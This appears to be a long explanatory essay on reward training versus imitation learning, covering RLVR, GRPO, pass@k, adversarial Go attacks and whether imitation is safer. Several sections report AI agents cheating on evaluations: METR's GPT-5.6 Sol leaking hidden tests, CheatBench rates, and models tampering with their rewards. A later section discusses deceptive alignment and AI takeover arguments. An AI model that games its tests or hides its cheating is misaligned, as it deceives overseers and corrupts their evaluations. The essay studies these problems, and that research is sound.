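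A score can mislead even when the program does nothing improper. Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A program writes 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score is about 4.6, but the answer's true quality is only about 2.3. The other half is error, because choosing the highest score also favours answers whose errors raised their scores.

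In this example the chosen answer is still much better than average, but optimisation can also make the true result worse, as it does when the program alters the tests. Phan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues that measured the problem in four domains and found that stronger optimisation can raise the score while lowering performance on the intended goal. They also cite a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which optimising too far for one reward model's score lowered the score from a more reliable one.

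Researchers call this reward hacking or reward gaming. According to Phan and colleagues, Anthropic had to undo part of a training run in which its models had learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Controlled studies have found that the behaviour can spread. In a 2024 study, training that rewarded simple forms of gaming led some models to tamper with the reward itself.

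### A measurement that depended on the scoring

Cheating makes it harder to measure what a program can do. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation included more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

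METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

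| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and they differ only in how METR scored the cheating. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer as the same as working it out.

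METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not far beyond its competitors. It was somewhat reassured that the model cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious misbehaviour. If METR saw less cheating in a later model, it would have to work out whether the model had become more honest or better at hiding its cheating.

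### How common cheating is

Phan and colleagues designed CheatBench to measure cheating across many kinds of work. Each task gives an AI agent, a model that can use software tools, a difficult assignment and an opportunity to cheat. In one task, the agent must use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image file contains a pointer to another file with the coordinates. It counts as cheating if the agent tries to read that file, but not if it only notices the pointer.

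Across ten categories, the nine agents had average cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. A single agent's rate could also vary greatly between kinds of task. GPT-6 Astra never looked up the existing fix in the software tasks, but it cheated in every attempt at tedious calculations. In a protein design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work and opened the file in its next action.

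Adding "Don't cheat!" or an instruction to work independently often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it, and one of these reminders made Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat more. Cheating also fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence of a chess task to ask agents to show their ability against other players rather than beat the best chess programs.

These rates apply to tasks that the researchers built to tempt the agents, so they do not measure how often the same agents cheat in ordinary use. A low rate does not prove that an agent is honest, because it may cheat in ways that were not possible in these tasks. The benchmark also cannot show how much of the cheating comes from reward training, because it compares finished products that differ in many other ways.

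### Correct answers with unused reasoning

An automatic check of the final answer also does not score a model's written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how rewarding only the answer affects that reasoning. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on each of 40 puzzle tasks and measured two properties of its reasoning before and after training.

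The first measure is causal importance. The researchers cut the reasoning off at each point, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If cutting makes no difference, the model's answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began. The second measure is sufficiency. Another model tries to work out the answer from the reasoning, once with the question and once without it. If its two answers agree, the reasoning is clear enough to understand without the question.

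Accuracy improved with training, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of the puzzles without reasoning, so they trained it again to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, the model that reasoned was about five percentage points less accurate than the one that answered directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. Reasoning had little effect on the answers in the low-scoring tasks, so the reward did little to keep it informative. The low scores are therefore not evidence of deception.

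This is still a problem for anyone who reads the reasoning to check how the model reached its answer. Yu and colleagues found two remedies. For one, they took eight tasks where both measures had fallen close to zero and trained the model to imitate 64 worked explanations from a stronger model before giving it the same reward training. Causal importance, which the reward did not measure, ended near 0.4 instead of 0.05, and accuracy was higher too.

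The other remedy was to add causal importance or sufficiency to the reward, which improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy. A model could raise its sufficiency score simply by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed restatements of the question before scoring. The experiments tested models with at most 7 billion parameters, mostly on puzzles, so the results may differ for much larger models.

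### Beating superhuman Go programs

A program can fail even when its score is exact. The rules of Go define winning perfectly, but self-play can still leave a program with blind spots, and an opponent trained to find them can beat it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a very strong open-source program that learned much as AlphaZero did. Their attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It searched ahead using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

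The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could change the result, and trained a second attacker.

The second attacker lets KataGo surround one of its groups with a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo does not respond until it is too late. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman. More search was not enough to correct KataGo's misjudgement of the ring, as the attack still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

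The attackers were weak enough at Go for amateurs to beat them, yet they beat KataGo, which beats professionals. Human experts also learned to carry out the ring attack without a computer's help, and it worked against several other superhuman programs. A high Elo rating shows how well a program does against typical opponents, but it is a poor guide to how badly the program can do against an opponent who has studied its weaknesses.

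Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already started some self-play games from positions that featured the ring attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the vulnerability came from the convolutional networks that the other programs used. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

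| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Practice on ring positions | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
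| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped KataGo beat the original attack consistently, and the separate attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when its opponent examined 4,096 positions per move. But KataGo had learned to counter particular versions of the ring without learning how to defend against it in general. Each defended program remained vulnerable to new versions, even though people find the differences minor and can easily learn to defend against them all.

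Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did in its league, but they did not test this in Go.

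## Language models: human text, demonstrations and checked answers

In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can score a language model's answers almost as exactly as a board game is scored. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts, using these checks to score them. RLVR has raised scores sharply, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

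### Scoring a group of answers

A common form of RLVR uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used it to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by repeating this cycle:

1. The model receives 32 questions and writes 16 answers to each, sampling at a temperature of 1.
2. A program gives each answer one reward for being correct and another for keeping to the required format.
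3. The trainer compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the whole group of 16 answers to the same question.
4. The update makes every token in the better answers more likely and every token in the worse answers less likely.

The third step gives each answer an advantage, A:

A = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring the format reward. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare correct answer has a large effect on the model.

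A question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update if all 16 answers succeed or if, as in Verma's failed run, they all fail. When the model has a 1% chance of solving a question in one attempt, all 16 answers fail 85% of the time.

GRPO uses the group average as the baseline, so it doesn't need a value function like AlphaGo's, which for a language model would usually mean a second network about as large as the first. GRPO also limits how much one batch can change the model, and it adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

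*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in GRPO that can make wrong answers grow longer during training. GRPO divides an answer's advantage evenly among its tokens, so each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a wrong 100-token answer. A corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the bias and produces shorter answers with the same accuracy. Longer answers after RLVR are therefore not always a sign of better reasoning.

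### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because it hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking. The model generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, which is similar to the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run.

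The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. R1-Zero's accuracy with one answer per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. Some accounts, such as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), give 71.0% instead of 77.9% because the first version of DeepSeek's report used that figure.

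R1-Zero scored well above the average human competitor, which is the weakest of the three meanings of "superhuman". Some competitors answer every question correctly.

The model also began to write much longer answers, in which it checked its steps and tried alternatives, although the reward training included no examples of this. Part of the improvement came after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and length jumped.

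DeepSeek had already released another model, DeepSeek-V3, built on the same pretrained base. It trained V3 with supervised fine-tuning and a more conventional form of reinforcement learning.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2% | 50.0% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% |
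| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 12.2% |

R1-Zero did far better on tasks whose automatic checks resembled its training reward, but it was much worse at following instructions. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which the reward did not penalise.

Only the last part of R1-Zero's training omitted demonstrations. Its base model had first learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of existing text. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. The researchers credit the text with enabling the base model to produce plausible solutions for selection during reinforcement learning. Despite its name, R1-Zero is therefore more like the original AlphaGo than AlphaGo Zero.

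### What repeated attempts measure

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will usually look unable to solve it. Researchers therefore also measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 256, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If training raised p to 50%, the model would seem to have gained a new skill to an observer who allowed only one attempt, although the old model would very likely have found the answer within 256 attempts.

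Average accuracy can also rise while the number of solvable problems falls. This can happen when training makes a model better at the half of a test it finds moderately difficult and worse at the half it finds hard.

| | Success per attempt, moderate half | Success per attempt, hard half | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96.2% |
| After training | 60% | 0.1% | 30.05% | 61.3% |

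Pass@1 nearly triples, yet someone who could check 256 attempts would do better with the old model.

Pass@k is an imperfect measure of ability, because even random typing will produce a correct solution if k is large enough. Guessing is a more practical concern on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked such numbers at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. A model whose answers vary more makes more distinct guesses, so it may have a higher pass@256 without better reasoning.

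Failing all 256 attempts at a problem doesn't prove that a model can't solve it, either. At the 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with any success rate up to about 1.2% per attempt.

### Whether the training adds ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current RLVR mostly selects solutions the base model could already produce. Their mathematics experiments compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RLVR. Each model had up to hundreds of attempts at each problem, and up to 1,024 in some tests. The problems ranged from school to olympiad level.

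The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The researchers found the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible, and in problems with pictures. Verma's smaller experiment also fits this pattern, since training raised accuracy on the first attempt but lowered it over 64 attempts.

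To check whether the base models were merely guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The base model and the trained model each solved 25 of these. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning on 24, and the trained model on 23. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

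The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could easily have written them. This part of the evidence is thin because it came from 16 answers to each of two problems.

The trained models' answers were less varied, but that did not fully explain their lower coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems over many attempts. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. The researchers limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much more training would let a model surpass its base. The models in their main experiments were also far smaller than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters.

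Two studies repeated the comparison with models trained by GRPO. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026), a workshop paper from July, used olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, with 256 attempts per problem, and averaged results over three training runs. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in October, used all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 512 attempts at each.

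| Model and test | pass@1, before and after | pass@256, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH | 10.2% → 25.1% | 69.1% → 68.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 10.3% → 19.8% | 61.6% → 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 19.8% → 28.3% | 68.3% → 66.8% |

The models did much better when given one attempt, but their coverage barely changed. The fall in the first row is about as large as the typical variation between training runs. These results support the claim that RLVR mainly makes success more frequent, but they are weak evidence that it reduces the number of problems the models can solve.

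### Where coverage is lost

A stable total can hide large changes in which problems a model solves. Zhou divided 3,000 problems by how often the base model succeeded. The losses were concentrated in a boundary group, which the base model solved on fewer than 10% of attempts but had a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. By the pass@k formula, the success rate for this group was between about 0.2% and 10% per attempt. Pass@256 on these problems fell by 39 percentage points.

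Zhou attributes the loss to a shortage of evidence. A solution with a 1% chance of appearing in any one answer is absent from 92% of groups of eight answers, so training can rarely reinforce it. Updates from other problems change the same parameters and can make the solution even rarer.

To test this, Zhou had the base model attempt each training problem eight times. If all eight attempts failed, training kept the new model close to the base model on that problem instead of applying the reward. Pass@1 rose to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, both higher than with ordinary GRPO.

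The experiment covers one model family, and some of its counts are hard to reconcile. Zhou reports that ordinary GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems, but elsewhere puts the number lost across all groups at 201. The improvement in overall scores is firmer evidence than the size of the boundary losses.

### Whether new problems become solvable

The total can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a reply to Yue and colleagues, tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but as training continued, the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. Limiting updates to the hardest group of training problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

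Chance can explain part of such a result. A model that solves a problem on 0.2% of attempts will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. If the same model tries 256 more times, it will solve the problem about 40% of the time without any training. A rise in total pass@256 is better evidence, since lucky gains and unlucky losses should roughly cancel out.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported such a rise in June. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds, each with these stages:

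1. The model makes 256 attempts at every training problem, which shows how hard each problem is for it.
2. A teacher model writes worked solutions to between 20 and 43 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. GRPO trains the model on a range of problems chosen so that some attempts succeed.

The new method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 500 competition problems in MATH500, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. But on AIME 2025, ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the new method did.

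Each round of the experiment supplied new demonstrations as well as reward, so it does not show that reward alone can extend a model's abilities. Cai and colleagues report no version that imitated the teacher's solutions without the later reward training, so they cannot tell how much of the gain came from imitation and how much from reward. When rewards are rare, the usual remedy is to imitate first and optimise results afterwards, and their method is a version of this.

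The paper's measurements also have problems. It gives two single-attempt scores, 63.9% and 46.1%, for the same trained model on MATH500. One of its starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored 0% on AIME 2024 in one attempt and 16.7% in 256, whereas DeepSeek's own evaluation gave it 86% in one attempt. A short limit on answer length would produce such a gap. If that is the cause, some of the "new" abilities may only reflect learning to finish answers within the limit.

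### A few decisions in each answer

Zhang and colleagues examined which of a trained model's choices produced its higher score. They ran Qwen3-4B and its RLVR-trained version side by side, using the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed and sampling from the base model everywhere else.

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combined program recovered 90.5% of the improvement on AIME. These scores come from 16 attempts per problem:

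| Method | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Combined program | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Starting the base model's answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain, even though the base model wrote the rest by itself. In this case the base model clearly had some ability that its usual openings did not bring out.

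Later choices mattered more, and simple rules could not reproduce them. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting the word at fixed places in the base model's answers lowered accuracy to 4.5%. When the combined program solved problems that the base model had failed, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. The useful skill seems to be choosing the right word for a particular point in the argument.

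The experiment also helps show how much of the improvement comes from greater consistency, which may have accounted for some of AlphaGo's gain from self-play. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the base model scored about 10% when it sampled and 15% when it always took its top choice. The trained model scored 23%. Greater consistency therefore accounts for some of the improvement, but not most of it. A more elaborate way of favouring the base model's likely answers did no better than taking the top choice.

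With 256 attempts, the combined program solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically reliable, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The combined program can therefore benefit from the trained model's decisions without the loss of variety that normally accompanies them. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created solutions the base model could never have reached, which no finite number of attempts could prove.

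*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also points towards selection. It concludes that RLVR changes which outputs a model produces but not how the model represents arithmetic errors internally.

The distinction between "selects" and "adds" is less clear than the words suggest. In the task with 20 two-way choices, raising the chance of each correct choice from 50% to 95% would raise the success rate from about one in a million to 36%. Every correct choice was already available before training, but the untrained policy would have solved the task too rarely to be practical.

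### Imitation and reward on the same tasks

DeepSeek trained its final model, DeepSeek-R1, by alternating between the two signals, and measured its performance after each stage. All the models in this table started from the same pretrained base.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reward training only | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| R1 after imitating thousands of examples | 59.0% | 71.7% |
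| R1 after reward training on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| R1 after a second, larger round of imitation | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| R1 after a second round of reward training | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The first round of imitation made the model much better at following instructions than R1-Zero. It also raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, so a model can learn to reason at length from examples if they are available.

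DeepSeek argues that supervised fine-tuning can limit a model's performance because human solutions often leave out the checking and reflection that led to them. The evidence is mixed. The final R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME but lower on the Chinese olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). The two models' training differed in many other ways, and DeepSeek attributes R1's early weakness to the small number of examples.

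*VBVR-Pro* (2026) makes a closer comparison on visual reasoning puzzles. On a scale from 0 to 1, supervised fine-tuning scored 0.503 and RLVR, which took its reward from an exact check, scored 0.548. On kinds of puzzle absent from the reward training, supervised fine-tuning scored 0.328 and RLVR scored 0.377. A third method, which took its reward from a vision-language model, scored only 0.508 overall and soon stopped improving, so much of RLVR's advantage depended on the quality of the reward.

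Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not guarantee better results on new tasks. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes models that learned the intended strategy through RLVR and used it successfully on familiar problems, but fell back on a brittle alternative in other domains.

Imitation can outperform reinforcement learning when the teacher is strong enough. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers and applied large-scale reinforcement learning to another. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, the first scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and the second 47.0%. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

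This matches the results with Stockfish's student in chess. A small model can gain more from copying a very strong player than from practising alone. But reward training produced R1's reasoning, so the comparison does not show that imitating human examples could have produced it.

### Checking can be easier than producing

Reward training often helps even when the reward comes only from people's judgements. This is puzzling because a reward model learned from human comparisons cannot contain more information than the comparisons do, and a trainer could fit the policy to them directly, without a reward model or any trial and error.

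Gokul Swamy and colleagues offer an explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). They prove that the direct and indirect routes lead to the same policy under idealised conditions, but argue that the indirect route needs less data when recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. The trainer can then learn a simple checker from a modest number of comparisons, and reinforcement learning has to search only the policies that the checker rates highly, rather than every policy a network could represent.

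The list of prime products is an extreme case, because multiplying two primes is far easier than factorising their product. A checker can test every attempt the learner makes, whereas a demonstration gives it only one solution to copy.

Swamy and colleagues tested their explanation on summarising. Reinforcement learning with a learned reward normally improved the summaries, but the advantage disappeared when they asked for summaries of only two words, which are about as easy to write as to judge. This result supports their explanation, although summarising is only one task.

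The case is simpler in RLVR because the trainer starts with a checker instead of learning one. If this explanation is right, reward training should help least on work that takes as much skill to judge as to do. A weak judge of such work would also give the model more errors to exploit.

### Learning from experience or starting from text

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that future systems should learn mostly from long periods of acting in the world and observing the results. A health assistant, for example, could get part of its reward from a person's sleep and heart rate instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice. Silver and Sutton expect high-quality human data to run out, and they point out that, by definition, it doesn't include new theorems or technologies.

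They also object to training machines to imitate human reasoning. A system trained on how people thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Neither could have improved on those explanations without testing its ideas against the world.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, proves theorems in a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated around 100 million more through practice. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

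AlphaProof is evidence that learning from results works after a start on human data, which few of Silver and Sutton's critics would dispute. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is testing the more ambitious idea that a system can acquire its knowledge from experience without first imitating people. To succeed, it would have to build a system that is broadly competent outside games, where no designer can supply exact rules for everything that matters.

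Others think text-trained models are the right place to start. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has compared pretraining to a crude substitute for evolution, which builds a great deal into animals before they learn anything for themselves. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes reinforcement learning as bringing out potential that pretrained models already have.

The rarity of rewards under random guessing supports this view. A model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write a particular three-token answer about once in 125 trillion attempts, and R1-Zero's whole training run contained about 5 million attempts. But its base model could already solve 15.6% of AIME problems at the start of training, so its first groups of answers included successes to reinforce.

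Language is also a matter of convention, like much of the play in Diplomacy. A program could discover arithmetic through experience, but nothing would lead it to invent English. Useful systems therefore need some human data, but it does not follow that they need to imitate human reasoning about mathematics or physics.

### Evidence from new mathematics

Research mathematics is a stronger test than a competition, because no demonstrator has solved the problem. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, passed this test on some problems whose solutions can be scored. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the system builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm.

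Nobody could have copied that result from the human record. But the system found it by search, without changing the language models' parameters, much as AlphaGo's search could choose moves that its human-trained policy rated unlikely. The result depended on both human text, which taught the models to write plausible programs, and the score, which identified the few that worked, so it is weak evidence of what either could do alone.

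A new theorem from a model trained with RLVR would leave the same ambiguity. To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary the human data and the reward independently in otherwise identical large models. Of the experiments described here, DeepSeek's come closest. They partly separate the effect of later demonstrations from that of the reward, but every model was pretrained on the same 14.8 trillion tokens. The studies of Qwen and Llama models likewise began with pretrained networks, so they measure only what reward adds to a model of human text.

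## Whether imitation is safer, and what that safety costs

Training on results can make a program outperform its demonstrators, but it also rewards cheating whenever the score is wrong. Some researchers have therefore argued that advanced AI would be safer if it only imitated people. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter claim that an advanced imitator would very likely not cause human extinction, whereas they think highly capable reinforcement learners that plan over the long term plausibly would.

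### The argument from resemblance

Their argument has these steps:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who gained such control would then accept human extinction.
3. A program that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to distinguish from a human.
4. An advanced imitator of humans would be hard to distinguish from one.
5. An advanced imitator would therefore be very unlikely to take control and let humanity die out.

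The premises about people are hard to dispute, so the argument depends mainly on how closely an advanced imitator would resemble a human. The cloning loss barely penalises rare departures from human behaviour. If a model gives one-billionth of its probability to actions no human would take, its average loss is only about 0.000000001 higher than a perfect copy's. A widely used model that took a billion actions a day would take about one such action a day.

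The argument therefore also depends on these rare departures being ordinary mistakes. This is plausible, because a single slip is usually a blunder, while taking control of humanity would require a long series of well-chosen actions. The copies that failed in driving and racing games failed through incompetence.

The conclusion covers only extinction. People lie, steal and start wars, and a faithful copy of them might do the same.

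### Three objections

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, and in most of them some part of the imitator takes over its behaviour. The three below seem the hardest to dismiss.

David Krueger objects that "achieve X" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would". A learner biased toward simple rules might model some human actions as optimal, then pursue X optimally itself, which could include seizing control of anything that might interfere. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learned rule has to fit all the data, and a rule that people act like people in most situations but optimally in a few special ones is more complicated than a rule that they always act like people. They add that no human has ever behaved optimally in the sense of taking over the world to secure a goal.

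This reply is convincing for situations the data cover, but less so for new ones. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues, including Hutter and Bengio (2024), study an ideal imitator that weighs every possible explanation of its data by simplicity. One explanation is that the demonstrator acts normally until some unprecedented event, then pursues a reward optimally. Until that event happens, the data fit this explanation as well as they fit the ordinary one.

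If the switch takes 30 extra bits to describe, this explanation gets 2⁻³⁰, or about a billionth, of the weight of the ordinary one. An imitator that samples its actions would almost never take the actions this explanation predicts, so the reply to Krueger still holds for pure imitation. But a system that searches the imitator's possible actions for ones with high reward could find them.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a different danger, called deceptive alignment, in 2019. A network might develop a part with goals of its own, which behaves well during training so that training will not change it, and pursues its goals after deployment. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples concerned reinforcement learning, and give two reasons to doubt that an imitator would develop such a part:

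- It would have no reason to model the effects of its actions on the outside world, because predicting human behaviour rewards only what happens inside the computation.
- Its only useful job during training would be to approve the network's imitation of people. A constant "yes" would do that equally well, so training should put its parameters to better use.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. If the deceptive part always outputs "yes" during training, replacing it with a constant doesn't by itself lower the loss. Training would have no reason to replace it unless it favoured simpler networks or the parameters could be put to better use. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this reply depends on the network's architecture and is not conclusive.

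Paul Christiano's objection applies to predictors that consider very many explanations of their data. One explanation is that intelligent beings in another universe are producing the data, imitating humans accurately until a deliberate, well-timed mistake can give them influence over our world. Christiano considers this possible rather than likely. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would have to choose which world to imitate from some range of important worlds, so an explanation that draws from the same range directly, without the beings, should be simpler.

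That answer works if the range has a short description that doesn't mention the beings. If the shortest description is "whatever worlds such beings would choose", leaving the beings out does not make the description any shorter. The dispute is about ideal predictors, and how much it applies to neural networks of a practical size is unclear.

### What a frozen copy loses

Even if imitation is safe, a system trained by it may not be able to do the work people want from advanced AI. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a person keeps learning for months and years, while a trained copy does not. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze a frontier model's parameters when they deploy it. The model can look up stored notes about a user, but its parameters do not change in response to its mistakes.

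Byrnes's main example is a network that learns the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning over a million steps. A transformer trained on records of the network's entire training could learn to play as the network did at any recorded stage. To keep improving, the transformer would have to do with frozen weights what the network does by changing its weights over millions of steps. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, although an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do it.

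He proposed a similar test in chess. Researchers would train AlphaZero to a rating of 2500, then train a transformer on its entire history up to that point. If the transformer had learned how AlphaZero improves, it should continue improving to 3500 without further weight updates. Success would be obvious, because by the Elo formula a 2500-rated player would score only about three points in 1,000 games against a 3500-rated one.

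Byrnes's example for human learning is an imagined language model whose training data contain no linear algebra. He predicts that it could not use a textbook to make further progress, however many notes it wrote, because each new idea depends on several others it doesn't understand. Nobody has run this experiment. One critic replied that notes let a model build on its earlier conclusions, so it might gradually work out explanations it can use. Byrnes answered that notes are just more text that the model has to understand with the same weights.

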